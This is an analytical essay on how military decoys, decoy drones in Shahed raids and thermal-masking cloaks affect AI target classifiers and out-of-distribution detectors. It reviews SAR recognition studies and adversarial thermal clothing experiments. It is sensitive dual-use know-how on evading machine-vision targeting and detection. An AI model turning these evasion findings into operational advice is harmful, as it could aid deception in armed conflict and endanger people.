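The wooden HIMARS apparently fooled people watching drone video, and the F-16 at Kanatove may have done so too. But no published test of a ground decoy against a target classifier is known, let alone one that recorded an OOD detector's scores. Armies and manufacturers may well have run such tests in secret. The closest public result is probably from COCO-O, where a more modern object detector was better at finding toys and sculptures of the objects it knew, though these were not military decoys.

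The opposite claim, that AI will expose decoys, is hardly better supported. Robitaille cites sources claiming that image recognition can detect small errors in a decoy's texture, shadows and shape, and that radar can distinguish a decoy from the real thing by its reflection. Sensors that record many wavelengths could identify the material. These are reasonable expectations about what a sensor could measure, but Robitaille gives no test results for any of them. Robitaille also writes that Inflatech's M270 decoy copies the real launcher's radar and heat signatures, so manufacturers are evidently trying to reduce the differences that sensors could detect.

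Reports conflict on how well decoys work against people. The Post wrote that the wooden launchers could be indistinguishable from real ones through a drone's camera, while Business Insider reports that drone operators can tell a real tank from a fake relatively easily. Both could be true, because a lot depends on the drone's height, the decoy's quality and whether the operator has time for a second look.

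According to Robitaille, the US Army manual FM 20-3 (1999) refers to several studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks". The effect was greatest when the plan included decoys.

The measure is useful because it records whether the attacker struck the right object, not just whether the attacker noticed something. But the sentence Robitaille quotes from the manual doesn't describe the sensors or give the number of trials or the size of the effect. Given the period, the attackers were presumably people, not neural networks. The studies support the claim that decoys have worked against trained soldiers, but they can't show how a present-day classifier would respond.

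Robitaille also mentions a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away and delayed the pilot in identifying the actual threats. That is strikingly close, but the example involves only one pilot in one exercise.

### Good enough to cost time

Alexander and Burlison argue in a Modern War Institute article that the US Army should give its air defence units medium-fidelity decoys, which look real to a reconnaissance drone at altitude but not necessarily up close. Soldiers can make them from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A perfect decoy is expensive and may be unnecessary when the enemy's video is poor.

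Their argument also depends on how people behave around the decoy. A Ukrainian team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and people attend to the decoy after a strike, which makes the attackers more confident that they hit something real. Ukrainian Patriot crews also strictly limit their radio and radar emissions, so a silent decoy is less suspicious than it would be if real Patriots transmitted all the time.

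The article opens with Russian drones destroying a fake Patriot that Russian bloggers later recognise as wood. It sets the episode in eastern Ukraine but gives no date, so the story is best read as an illustration. The officers accept that an enemy can often identify a decoy by inspecting it more closely or reviewing the attack footage. They argue that by then the decoy has already delayed the enemy and given the real unit time to fire or move.

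They extend this argument to weapons that recognise targets automatically, which they list among the reasons for having decoys that are merely good enough. They offer no evidence about such weapons. An automatic weapon may be easier to fool than a team of analysts, because it can strike without anyone studying the footage first. It may also be harder to fool, because its classifier can examine every frame as the weapon approaches and doesn't get tired or excited about a rare target.

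Makers of decoys claim that a decoy is useful even when the enemy suspects it is fake. Forces News reports that Talanov's decoys can cause disruption and doubt, especially when soldiers move them to new positions. His designs include a heat source because a thermal camera might reveal a cold vehicle as a decoy. Talanov has a commercial interest in the claim, but the reasoning makes sense, since a soldier who has found three fake launchers has to look longer at the fourth.

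Replicas would still take up people's time even if the OOD detector worked. Suppose a drone finds two real launchers and eight replicas, and its detector correctly flags all eight replicas. If a person needs three minutes to review each flag, the reviews take 24 minutes, during which a real launcher could fire and drive away. Preventing eight wrong attacks is worth that delay if munitions are scarce, but less so if they are cheap drones and the real launchers are about to leave.

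Checks that don't rely on appearance could reduce both the errors and the delay. Robitaille recounts that Serbian forces in the Kosovo war, whose decoys included inflatable bridges, made some decoys less credible by placing them where there were no roads or other infrastructure. Software with a map could flag a bridge without a road or a fighter on a disused airfield. The enemy would presumably then choose better places, but that restricts where it can put decoys and may require it to put them near things it wants to protect.

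### Radar detectors that reject near matches

Research on radar images provides the best reason to think that a detector could catch a decoy. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Researchers have tried to train SAR systems to reject vehicles that closely resemble the known ones, which is harder than rejecting random objects.

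Inkawhich tested this at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), using MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. He trained a classifier on seven randomly chosen vehicles, used the other three as unknown targets, and averaged the results over 250 randomised runs. Since the ten vehicles include both the T-62 and the T-72, the detector would have had to reject one tank while accepting the other in some runs.

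His main technique, called outlier exposure, gives the classifier examples of things that it should not recognise. He used about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of which showed ship-like objects. For an image of a known vehicle, training pushes the classifier towards the correct label. For an outlier, it pushes the classifier towards giving each of the seven labels the same probability, 1/7. The quantity that training minimises is

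loss = error on known vehicles + 0.5 × departure from 1/7 on outliers.

The detector then scores images with MSP, after an adjustment that makes the probabilities less extreme. The classifier was not trained on any of the unfamiliar test images. The table gives AUROC with 25 labelled training images per known vehicle.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
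| Real vehicles of the three other types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on three backgrounds | 52.5–68.3% | 87.2–97.3% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

An AUROC of 84% is respectable for vehicles the classifier had never seen, and it suggests that a similar military vehicle will not always pass as familiar.

Outlier exposure contributed only 2.3 points of that 84%, though it made a very large difference on the easier sets. Adding images of the known vehicles helped much more. With outlier exposure but only one labelled image per vehicle, AUROC on the unknown vehicles was 56%, barely better than guessing. An army that wants to detect replicas should probably start by collecting many images of the real vehicles.

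In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) altered outliers to make them harder for the classifier, and using these nearly doubled detection performance over their baseline in key settings. Inkawhich's doctoral dissertation, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), also describes a system that collects samples where it operates and retrains on them. Detection improved quickly with few samples. This could help against a decoy that turns up repeatedly, though not on its first appearance.

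None of the unknown vehicles in these tests was built to imitate a known one. A T-62 resembles a T-72 because both are Soviet tanks. Inkawhich also removed the tanks and bulldozers from the simulated images because they might count as known vehicles. This was sensible for his purpose, but a simulated tank is about the closest thing in the data to a fake one. A decoy could be harder to reject than anything he tested, or easier if fabric or plywood reflects radar very differently from steel and the maker hasn't corrected for it.

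Inkawhich trained the classifier on radar images taken from 17 degrees above the horizon. Known vehicles viewed from 30 degrees scored about as low as the unknown types, so a threshold that caught most of the unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones at the steeper angle. Rainey and colleagues' detector had the same trouble with steep radar images. In a weapon, a detector strict enough to stop attacks on decoys would also stop attacks on real tanks whenever the aircraft viewed them from an unfamiliar angle.

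Networks trained on MSTAR may also be learning the ground around each vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A detector might therefore reject an unknown vehicle partly because the ground around it differs from the ground in the training images. A decoy parked in the same field as real tanks would not give the detector that clue. Inkawhich's tighter crops remove much of the surrounding ground, so the problem is probably smaller in his results, though nobody has measured by how much.

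Shaya also shows what can happen without a detector. Using a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, he trained a network on 30 types seen from the test angle and on the other ten seen only from an angle 45 degrees away. On test-angle images of those ten, the network was right 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the other 30 types. Random guessing among all 40 would have assigned 75% to those 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when the training images included no type seen from the test angle. Seeing only the 30 types from that angle had apparently taught the network to treat the angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of them.

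Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications, but he reports no confidence scores and did not test an OOD detector, which might have flagged some of them. He proposes that the system refer a target to a human analyst when the nearest training image of a candidate type was taken from a very different angle, since the system usually knows the angle of its own image. This would catch gaps in the training data, but not a decoy viewed from a familiar angle.

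Engineers usually tune a detector's threshold on a few samples of unknown targets, and it becomes less accurate as more new types appear, according to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024). An enemy whose inflatables stop drawing fire can order a different type, and the engineers then have to tune the threshold again.

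## Unarmed drones in the Shahed raids: a changed mix of targets

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that explodes when it reaches its target. Russia began launching imported Shaheds at Ukraine in 2022 and now builds its own version at Alabuga, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. Since 2024 it has also sent large numbers of decoy drones alongside the Shaheds. Like the ground replicas, these decoys imitate real weapons, but much of their effect comes from their numbers.

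In November 2024, the Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, named after the plan's Russian codename, traced the plan to late 2022, citing an anonymous person familiar with Russia's drone production. Armed drones would fly with dozens of decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam, so that defenders could not tell which drones were armed. The same person said the factory was making about 40 decoys a day and around 10 armed drones, which cost an estimated $50,000 each.

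### How many of the drones are decoys

The source and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, told the Associated Press that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated from production rates that only about a third of launches were Shaheds. The estimate is rough because factory output may differ from what the army launches.

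The data improved in September 2025, when Ukrainian officials began publishing the approximate number of strike drones in the raids. Anokhin (2026) calculates in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* that strike drones made up 58% of launches in September and October, 62% in November and 60% in December. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the share of Shaheds at 65% in April 2026.

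The Ukrainian General Staff counted 6,473 Russian strike drones in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put all launches that month at more than 8,740, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. These figures imply that about a quarter of the drones were decoys. The two counts may not use the same categories, but the share of decoys has probably fallen a good deal since 2024.

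Some decoys are armed. Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can't stop them all* reports that Ihnat has warned people not to touch the debris because soldiers have found explosive charges in it. Russia has also enlarged one of its main decoys, the Gerbera, into an attack drone with a 25 kg warhead. The share of drones that can kill is therefore higher than the share officials call strike drones.

### What the sensors can tell apart

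Radar gives the defenders a drone's speed, direction and altitude. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," Ihnat told the Associated Press. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Luneburg lens in the wreckage of a smaller decoy, the Parodiya. The lens reflects radar waves back towards their source, and UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s Parodiya Decoy Drone* explains that this makes the decoy look like a Shahed on radar.

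Speed is now more useful for telling armed drones from unarmed ones, because Russia launches many jet-powered Shaheds that reach up to 600 km/h. The General Staff reported that Ukraine stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds and 66% of jet-powered ones in October 2026. Those rates and its totals imply about 3,900 jet-powered and 2,550 conventional Shaheds. Ihnat counted 4,740 propeller-driven drones of all kinds, so only about 54% of those were strike drones. A fast drone is therefore very likely armed, while a slow one has about an even chance of being armed.

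Ukraine also detects drones by sound. NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) describes Sky Fortress, a network of about 14,000 sensors, as one of the systems that use sound and AI to track low-flying drones. But engine noise doesn't show whether a drone carries a warhead. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso reports that decoys have small petrol engines that sound like a Shahed's and give off similar heat, although it gives no measurements. Many drones also fly at 2,000 to 3,000 metres until their final approach, so sensors meant for low-flying drones may detect them late.

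Soldiers and cameras can see a drone's outline but not the payload inside. A Ukrainian air defence soldier with the call sign Rosmaryn told the Associated Press that his team learns what a drone was only after shooting it down. A camera on an interceptor could presumably get close enough to tell a Gerbera from a Shahed by its shape. Shape would have been a good guide to the payload in 2024, but it became less reliable when Russia put a warhead in the larger Gerbera. A warhead's weight might affect how a drone climbs or turns, though nobody seems to have published evidence that sensors can detect this.

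### Fake missiles on armed drones

Russia has also used visual deception on individual drones. In December 2025, ArmyInform's *R-60 Missile on a “Geran”* reported that Russia had fitted some Shaheds with the R-60, a Soviet air-to-air missile, to threaten the helicopters and aircraft that hunt them. Russia soon fitted imitations of the missile as well. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the imitations were meant to intimidate pilots and attract interceptor teams, which would all want to destroy such an important target.

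The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on 30 March 2026 that one downed drone with a fake missile still carried its standard warhead, according to Khomenko's summary in *Why Is Russia Putting Fake Air-to-Air Missiles on Shahed Drones*. The factory had built the drone in February. The inscription on the mock-up suggested serial production, according to *Росіяни створили дуже дивний "Шахед" з ракетою, яка насправді ніяка не ракета* by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. UNIAN also considers whether Russia was testing how the missile affects flight, but finds this less likely because Russia could test that more easily over its own territory.

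A classifier would be correct to label this drone "armed" but incorrect to label it "missile carrier". The mock-up poses the same problem for an OOD detector as an inflatable tank does.

### A classifier that gets worse without changing

The raids are only partly a case of label shift. For a classifier trained only on Shaheds, the first Gerbera was a new kind of object. Once engineers add Gerberas to the training data, a raid with more of them changes only the mix of targets, which is label shift. Armed Gerberas also change what armed drones look like, since some now resemble decoys.

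Label shift alone can make a classifier much less reliable. A hypothetical classifier calls 90% of armed drones "armed", but also 40% of decoys. The table shows its results on two raids of 100 drones.

| | 80 armed, 20 decoys | 40 armed, 60 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones called "armed" | 72 | 36 |
| Decoys called "armed" | 8 | 24 |
| "Armed" calls that are right | 90% | 60% |
| Armed drones called "decoy" | 8 | 4 |
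| Decoys called "decoy" | 12 | 36 |
| "Decoy" calls that are right | 60% | 90% |

If π is the share of armed drones in the raid, the chance that an "armed" call is right is

0.9π / [0.9π + 0.4(1 − π)].

The classifier's accuracy on each kind of drone is the same in both raids. Its "armed" calls become less reliable when the enemy adds decoys, and its "decoy" calls become less reliable when the enemy removes them. Removing decoys is more dangerous, because a defender who has learned to ignore "decoy" calls lets through four armed drones in the raid with 40 armed drones and eight in the raid with 80.

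An OOD detector that scores one drone at a time has nothing unusual to flag here, because every drone resembles some in the training data. Suppose it flags a share a of armed drones and a share d of decoys. If a share π of the drones in a raid are armed, the overall flag rate is πa + (1 − π)d. When a and d are both 5%, this rate is 5% whatever the mix. Even if the detector flagged 2% of armed drones and 10% of decoys, flags per 100 drones would rise only from about four to about seven between the two raids, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

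The classifier can still be useful even when its calls are often wrong. Suppose the defenders have 60 interceptors for the raid with 40 armed drones, and every interceptor hits. If they fire at the 60 drones called "armed", they destroy 36 armed drones and let four through. If they pick 60 drones at random, they destroy 24 armed drones on average and let 16 through. Label shift doesn't change which drones look more dangerous. But people or software make a mistake if they rely on a test with a different mix to treat an "armed" call as 90% certain, or a "decoy" call as permission to hold fire.

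### Estimating the mix

Software could try to work out the mix from the classifier's own calls. In the example, the share of drones called "armed" is q = 0.9π + 0.4(1 − π), so

π = (q − 0.4) / 0.5.

If the classifier labels 60 of 100 drones "armed", the estimate is that 40% are armed. If it labels 80 "armed", the estimate is 80%. This method doesn't require knowing which individual labels are right, and the software can start estimating while the raid is still in the air.

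The estimate needs a lot of drones to be precise. If the classifier's errors are independent, the estimate for a raid of 100 drones with 40% armed has a 95% margin of about 17 percentage points either way. The margin would be 6 or 7 points for the 653 drones that Russia launched on 5–6 December 2025, and about 27 points for a raid of 38, like the one on 27–28 October reported in Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s air defenses down 26 out of 38 Russian drones overnight*. Haze or wind that affects many drones at once would widen these margins.

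The method also needs a classifier that can tell the two kinds apart reasonably well. The 0.5 in the formula is the difference between 90% and 40%. If poor sensors lead the classifier to call 65% of armed drones and 60% of decoys "armed", the software must divide by 0.05 instead, and the margin of error for 100 drones exceeds the whole range from 0% to 100%. This is a serious obstacle because radar reportedly can't separate slow armed drones from decoys at all.

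The formula also requires the two error rates to stay the same. Suppose Russia improves its decoys so that the classifier calls 60% of them "armed", and sends 100 drones, 40 of them armed. The classifier makes 72 "armed" calls, and the formula estimates that 64% of the drones are armed. The defenders would wrongly conclude that Russia had sent more warheads, because the formula doesn't account for the better decoys.

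Another approach is to compare a whole raid with earlier ones. Dadalto and colleagues compare detector scores between batches of images, which could in principle reveal a changed mix if armed drones and decoys tend to get different scores. Simpler clues, such as speed and the size of the raid, are available early. Anokhin finds that large raids usually have a smaller share of strike drones, while in small ones the share can reach 80%. But size doesn't reliably predict the share on a given night, as some of his figures for December 2025 show.

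| Night in December 2025 | All drones | Strike drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 653 | 300 | 46% |
| 12–13 | 460 | 270 | 59% |
| 13–14 | 138 | 85 | 62% |
| 22–23 | 635 | 400 | 63% |
| 26–27 | 519 | 300 | 58% |

Two raids of almost the same size differed by 17 points. The counts of strike drones are approximate. Anokhin chose these nights because few drones hit their targets, so they aren't a random sample.

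Decoys also distort hit rates calculated from all launches. Anokhin counts 886 hits in December, which is 17% of all launches but 29% of strike drones. If Russia had sent twice as many decoys and everything else had stayed the same, the 17% figure would have been lower even though the defenders had stopped no more warheads.

Wreckage provides the most reliable labels, because an examiner can see whether the drone carried a warhead. But these labels come only after the raid, and collecting them requires people who can reach the debris and handle explosives safely. Wreckage is also a skewed sample, because an armed drone that reaches its target destroys much of the evidence. If crews fire first at drones that look armed, the wreckage will also contain too many of those. Engineers can correct for this if they know which drones the crews chose to fire at and which ones they missed.

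Wreckage is probably more useful for discovering a new type of drone than for tracking the nightly mix. The drone with the fake missile left the factory in February 2026, and Defense Express described it by the end of March. The press reported Ukrainian military intelligence's technical breakdown of the enlarged Gerbera around the beginning of November, although the agency may well have known about the warhead much earlier.

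### An enemy who varies the mix

All of these methods work best when the enemy keeps the mix steady. If the mix changes from night to night, last night's wreckage gives the wrong correction for tonight, and the estimate from live calls becomes reliable only after many drones have appeared and crews have already made many of their decisions. A defender can prepare for the worst by assuming that every raid is 80% armed, but will then use interceptors on many drones that they could have left until last with a correct estimate.

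There is no evidence that Russia varies the mix to confuse estimates of it. On three successive nights in October 2025, the Ukrainian air force counted about 60 Shaheds among 101 drones (59%), according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with 101 drones, air defenses take out most*, then about 70 among 100 (70%), according to Ukrinform (2025), and about 25 among 38 (66%). Part of the difference between these shares comes from rounding in the counts. Production and the choice of targets could explain the larger swings in December. Russia also has little reason to confuse the estimates while the defenders fire at nearly everything.

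### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

The Associated Press found in 2024 that Ukraine tried to stop every drone, even though it knew most were decoys. This is expensive, but letting armed drones through may cost more. Suppose an interceptor costs $5,000 and always hits, and an armed drone that gets through does $500,000 of damage on average. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 1%. In the earlier example, even a drone labeled "decoy" is well above that threshold, with a 10% chance of being armed in the raid with more decoys and a 40% chance in the other. A better estimate of the mix would affect the order in which crews fire, which matters most when they are about to run out of interceptors.

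Firing has other drawbacks. One type of decoy carries a live camera that helps Russia locate Ukrainian air defences, so a crew that shoots at it may reveal its own position. More powerful missiles also often arrive once the drones have exhausted the defences. But a crew that holds fire lets the decoy keep filming, and can't be sure that it is unarmed.

A halt trigger is riskier for people on the ground when it is on an automatic interceptor than when it is on an attack drone. If an interceptor stops because its software flags a target as uncertain, an armed Shahed may reach an apartment block. A jet-powered Shahed at 600 km/h covers 10 km for every minute a person spends reviewing the flag, and that person may have only the same radar point to go on as the software.

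## Thermal masking: targets that are never detected

In the drone raids, radar usually shows the defenders a point for each drone, and the hard part is identifying it. Thermal masking interferes with the earlier step of detection. It hides the heat of a soldier or vehicle from an infrared camera, so the person or software watching the image finds nothing to identify.

### What a thermal camera records

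A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off. People often contrast strongly with natural backgrounds, as *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) explains, but no particular temperature marks a person. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, tested a drone camera for finding poachers and had to rely on the difference between a body and its surroundings, because skin temperature changes during the day. If a person fills a share f of a pixel, the contrast in that pixel is roughly

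contrast = f × (apparent temperature of the person − temperature of the background).

A soldier who appears at 28°C against grass at 12°C and fills a quarter of a pixel raises that pixel's reading by about 4 degrees. A cloak keeps much of the body heat in, so the camera records the cooler outer surface. If that surface appears at 13°C, the contrast drops to a quarter of a degree. If it appears at 4°C, the contrast is −2 degrees and the soldier shows up as a cold spot. The cloak therefore has to match the background, and blocking more heat can make the soldier easier to detect.

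Vehicles have more heat to hide. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated parts as cues that can reveal a vehicle despite paint or branches. Nets and coatings can weaken these cues or break up their pattern, but a net that hides a truck parked since yesterday may not hide one that has just arrived.

### Cloaks and blankets at the front

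Both armies in Ukraine use thermal covers. Volunteers in the Ukrainian town of Kovel have made over 2,000 ponchos and now make about 100 a week, according to OKDIARIO's *En un pequeño taller de Kovel*. Cooperativa's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026) reports that soldiers need them because they often walk for hours or days to reach their positions. The figures below for how well the ponchos work are makers' claims rather than measurements. The volunteers say that a drone 50 to 100 metres up can mistake a covered soldier for a bush or a tree. The Ukrainian company STG claims that its poncho hides a soldier's heat at up to 100 metres in forest and 250 metres in the open, according to NextGenDefense.

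The failures are better documented. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's anti-drone cloaks are useless* (May 2025) described footage from the Lyman area in which Russian soldiers in thermal cloaks were clearly visible to Ukrainian drones. According to UNITED24 Media, the cloaks showed up as dark, cold spots against warmer ground. The most useful case comes from the military site Trench Art, because two soldiers in the same assault wore different blankets. The more expensive one roughly matched the night-time background, while the cheaper one appeared as a black square among trees and grass that had warmed up during the day. The drones killed the whole group, including the soldier with the better blanket, which suggests that one visible soldier may be enough to give away the others.

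A soldier who hides his heat can still be seen. In January 2026, a Ukrainian drone killed a Russian soldier as he walked across open snow in daylight, wearing a bulky white poncho. Euromaidan Press's *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin* notes that he was barely visible in the drone's thermal view and that the Ukrainians may have spotted him with an ordinary camera. Ukrainian operators also look for footprints, because compacted snow is warmer than loose snow.

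Movement makes masking harder. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian organisation behind one of the cloaks, told The Blaze that it keeps working as long as the wearer moves very slowly. That is a problem for soldiers who have to walk for hours. UNN's *More than armor*, which promotes a rival product, claims that cheap covers reveal the wearer after 20 minutes of active movement. The 20-minute figure may be a sales claim, but Brave1 had little reason to invent a weakness in its own cloak.

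None of this evidence gives a success rate. Most of the combat footage comes from the side whose drones found the soldiers, and a cloak that works leaves the enemy with no video to publish. Makers choose pictures in which their product works. The viewers also seem to have been people, so the footage doesn't show how well a target classifier would have performed.

### No object, no score

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually add an OOD detector to an object detector. The object detector proposes about 1,000 boxes that might contain something. It discards every box below a confidence threshold, and most designs then remove duplicates. The OOD detector scores only the remaining boxes. If masking lowers the confidence score of a soldier's box below the threshold, the OOD detector never receives that box.

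Let r be the chance that the object detector draws a box around a covered soldier, and q the chance that the OOD detector flags that box. The share of covered soldiers that the OOD detector flags is then r × q. If the object detector finds 20 of 100 covered soldiers and the OOD detector flags 18 of those, a test that counts only boxes gives a success rate of 90%, although the system flagged 18% of the soldiers.

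Montoya and colleagues found this gap in the field's standard benchmark. An object detector trained on driving scenes produced no box at all on 59% of the images in one set of unfamiliar objects, and the published AUROC and FPR95 figures excluded those images. When the team counted by object, the OOD detectors correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled a training class and, depending on the type of detector, 3% to 9% of the least similar ones.

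Newer methods mostly improve q. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compare each box only with boxes of known objects that have a similar size and the same contact with the image border. This is sensible because a small box naturally gets different scores from a large one. Their method reaches an AUROC of 97.5% on the same pair of image collections that produced the 59% figure. The two figures are compatible because the AUROC covers only the boxes that the detector produced.

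Lowering the confidence threshold would raise r but also put more boxes around rocks and bushes. Training can help too. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a method that produced 25% more boxes on unfamiliar objects at the same threshold. These percentages come from new kinds of object in everyday photographs. A soldier under a cloak is a known object with a changed appearance, so the percentages may not hold for him, although the mechanism should.

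If a weapon searching for soldiers misses one, it doesn't attack him, so there is nothing to halt. The halt trigger matters when the weapon attacks something else near the missed soldier. OKDIARIO reports that the Kovel ponchos also cover wounded soldiers awaiting evacuation. If one of them lies beside a truck, the OOD detector may score the truck as familiar and let the attack proceed. It can't warn the operator about the wounded soldier because it has no box for him.

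A mask that human observers notice might still work against software. A person spots a black square at once because it looks unnatural, but an object detector trained on warm people may not put a box around it. If the detector does recognise a person's outline, the OOD detector could flag the unusual coldness and stop the attack. Which happens probably depends on the training data. Thermal cameras can show heat as white or black, and a model trained on both kinds of image should find cold people more easily. No published test of this is known.

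### Scoring the whole image

An OOD detector that scores the whole image doesn't need a bounding box, so it could in principle react to an odd cold patch. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes detectors that flag images containing anything unusual from those that mark the unusual pixels. It supports the first kind, partly because the second still produces many false alarms.

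A soldier seen from a drone takes up very little of the image, which is a problem for the first kind because a single score for the whole scene will hardly change. From 100 metres up, Burke and colleagues' camera covered about 82 by 67 metres with 640 by 512 pixels, so each pixel was about 13 cm wide. A cloak covering one square metre takes up around 60 of the 328,000 pixels, or 0.02% of the image.

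Scoring small regions separately would give the patch more weight. But if software divides the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, it has 1,280 squares to judge. Even if it wrongly flags only one in a thousand, it raises more than one false alarm per image on average.

Real landscapes contain many harmless anomalies. Burke and colleagues used a simple rule that selected small, hot spots with strong local contrast. On one evening flight at 70 metres, it found 7 of the 25 people and made 289 detections, which included some objects counted twice. Hot rocks were the main source of error. The rule would also have missed a cold cloak, because its first step discarded all but the hottest 1% of pixels.

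*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) cites a study of colour images from a police search over forest, in which fewer than 3.5% of the anomaly detectors' alarms were correct. In the paper's own tests on colour images of mountain searches, a standard person detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms at new locations as its threshold had been set to allow at the original one. Neither result is for a thermal OOD detector, but a weapon that moves from fields to forest could well also produce more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow.

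If a weapon stops for every warm rock, its owner will probably make the detector so insensitive that it rarely goes off, and the detector may then ignore a cold patch too. One compromise would be to run the detector only on the area around a chosen target, just before the attack. This would reduce false alarms and might still reveal a covered person beside a truck, but it would need testing.

### Infrared clothing in the laboratory

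*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an object detector missed people in different clothes. The researchers filmed eight volunteers turning in front of an infrared camera at 3, 5 and 7 metres, and took 6,000 images from the videos. Some clothes showed a random pattern of cold areas, and others showed a pattern tuned to mislead this detector.

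| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random cold pattern | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Tuned cold pattern | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The tuned pattern worked less well on object detectors that the team hadn't used to design it. Six of these missed between 19% and 50% of the people. When the team tuned a new pattern against three object detectors together, the same six missed between 57% and 68%, so here too an enemy may not need the exact model it wants to fool. Defences helped only a little, and in simulation, training the object detector on such patterns reduced the miss rate from 86% to 75%.

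A military cloak is closer to plain insulation than to a tuned pattern, and plain insulation was much less effective against a detector. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, an earlier study by the same group (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), fully insulated clothing lowered an object detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false alarms, by 22.8%, compared with 64.6% for a tuned pattern. At close range, an insulated person probably still has the outline of a person.

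Adding an ordinary camera doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that other specially designed clothes evaded several models that combine visible and thermal images, from 2 to 15 metres away.

The cameras in these experiments are reasonably similar to a drone's, but the distances are much shorter. With Burke and colleagues' camera, a person 1.75 metres tall would be about 270 pixels tall at 5 metres. From 100 metres directly above, the same person is two to four pixels across. Zhu and colleagues found that the tuned pattern's effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, as its details blurred. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so the pattern would matter only at the end of an attack.

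Plain insulation, by contrast, may work better at long range. From far away, a person is just a small warm spot with no recognisable outline, so removing the warmth could remove the only clue. The weak laboratory result therefore doesn't show that cloaks are useless against a drone searching from 100 metres.

People are also much harder to detect from a drone than at close range, even without special clothing. When Venkat and Anjali trained a standard object detector on thermal drone images and tested it on separate recordings, it detected 54.5% of the people, with about one false alarm in every seven images. In Zhu and colleagues' close-range tests, a similar type of model detected over 90% of people in ordinary clothes.

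### Time of day and weather

The background's temperature changes, so a cover that works at dawn can fail in the evening. The table uses invented temperatures for a person who appears at 28°C without a cover and at 13°C with one.

| Background | Contrast without cover | Contrast with cover |
|---|---|---|
| Grass at dawn, 12°C | +16 degrees | +1 degree |
| Ground after a warm day, 20°C | +8 degrees | −7 degrees |
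| Sunlit ground, 29°C | −1 degree | −16 degrees |

At dawn, the cover hides the person almost completely. In the evening, it replaces a warm spot with a cold one of about the same contrast, which seems to be what happened to the soldier with the cheap blanket. On sunlit ground, the cover exposes a person who would have been nearly invisible without it. A real cover would warm up in the sun, so the contrast given for sunlit ground is too large, but the cover would still look colder than the ground.

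In field data, the background matters even without covers. When Burke and colleagues' students hid in woodland in Tanzania, the team's software found between 77% and 100% of them on morning flights, but 13% on a mid-afternoon flight, when the ground was about as warm as they were. There were only seven flights, and the students hid in different places each time, so the time of day may not explain the whole difference. *WiSARD* (2023), a collection of images from wilderness searches, includes a similar case in which a thermal model missed people on coastal rocks but a model using ordinary camera images found them.

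Thermal crossover is the loss of contrast between an object and its background when they reach similar temperatures. It also affects aircraft. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested object detectors on thermal images of drones, some of them labelled "TC", presumably for thermal crossover. One model missed 70% of the drones with this label and 31% of those without it.

Heat can also defeat a cover designed to mislead software. Zhu and colleagues found that their cold pattern faded when the air was above about 30°C, because the cold areas became almost as warm as the body. Fog made little difference at the short distances they tested; the miss rate was 75% in fog and 78% in sunshine.

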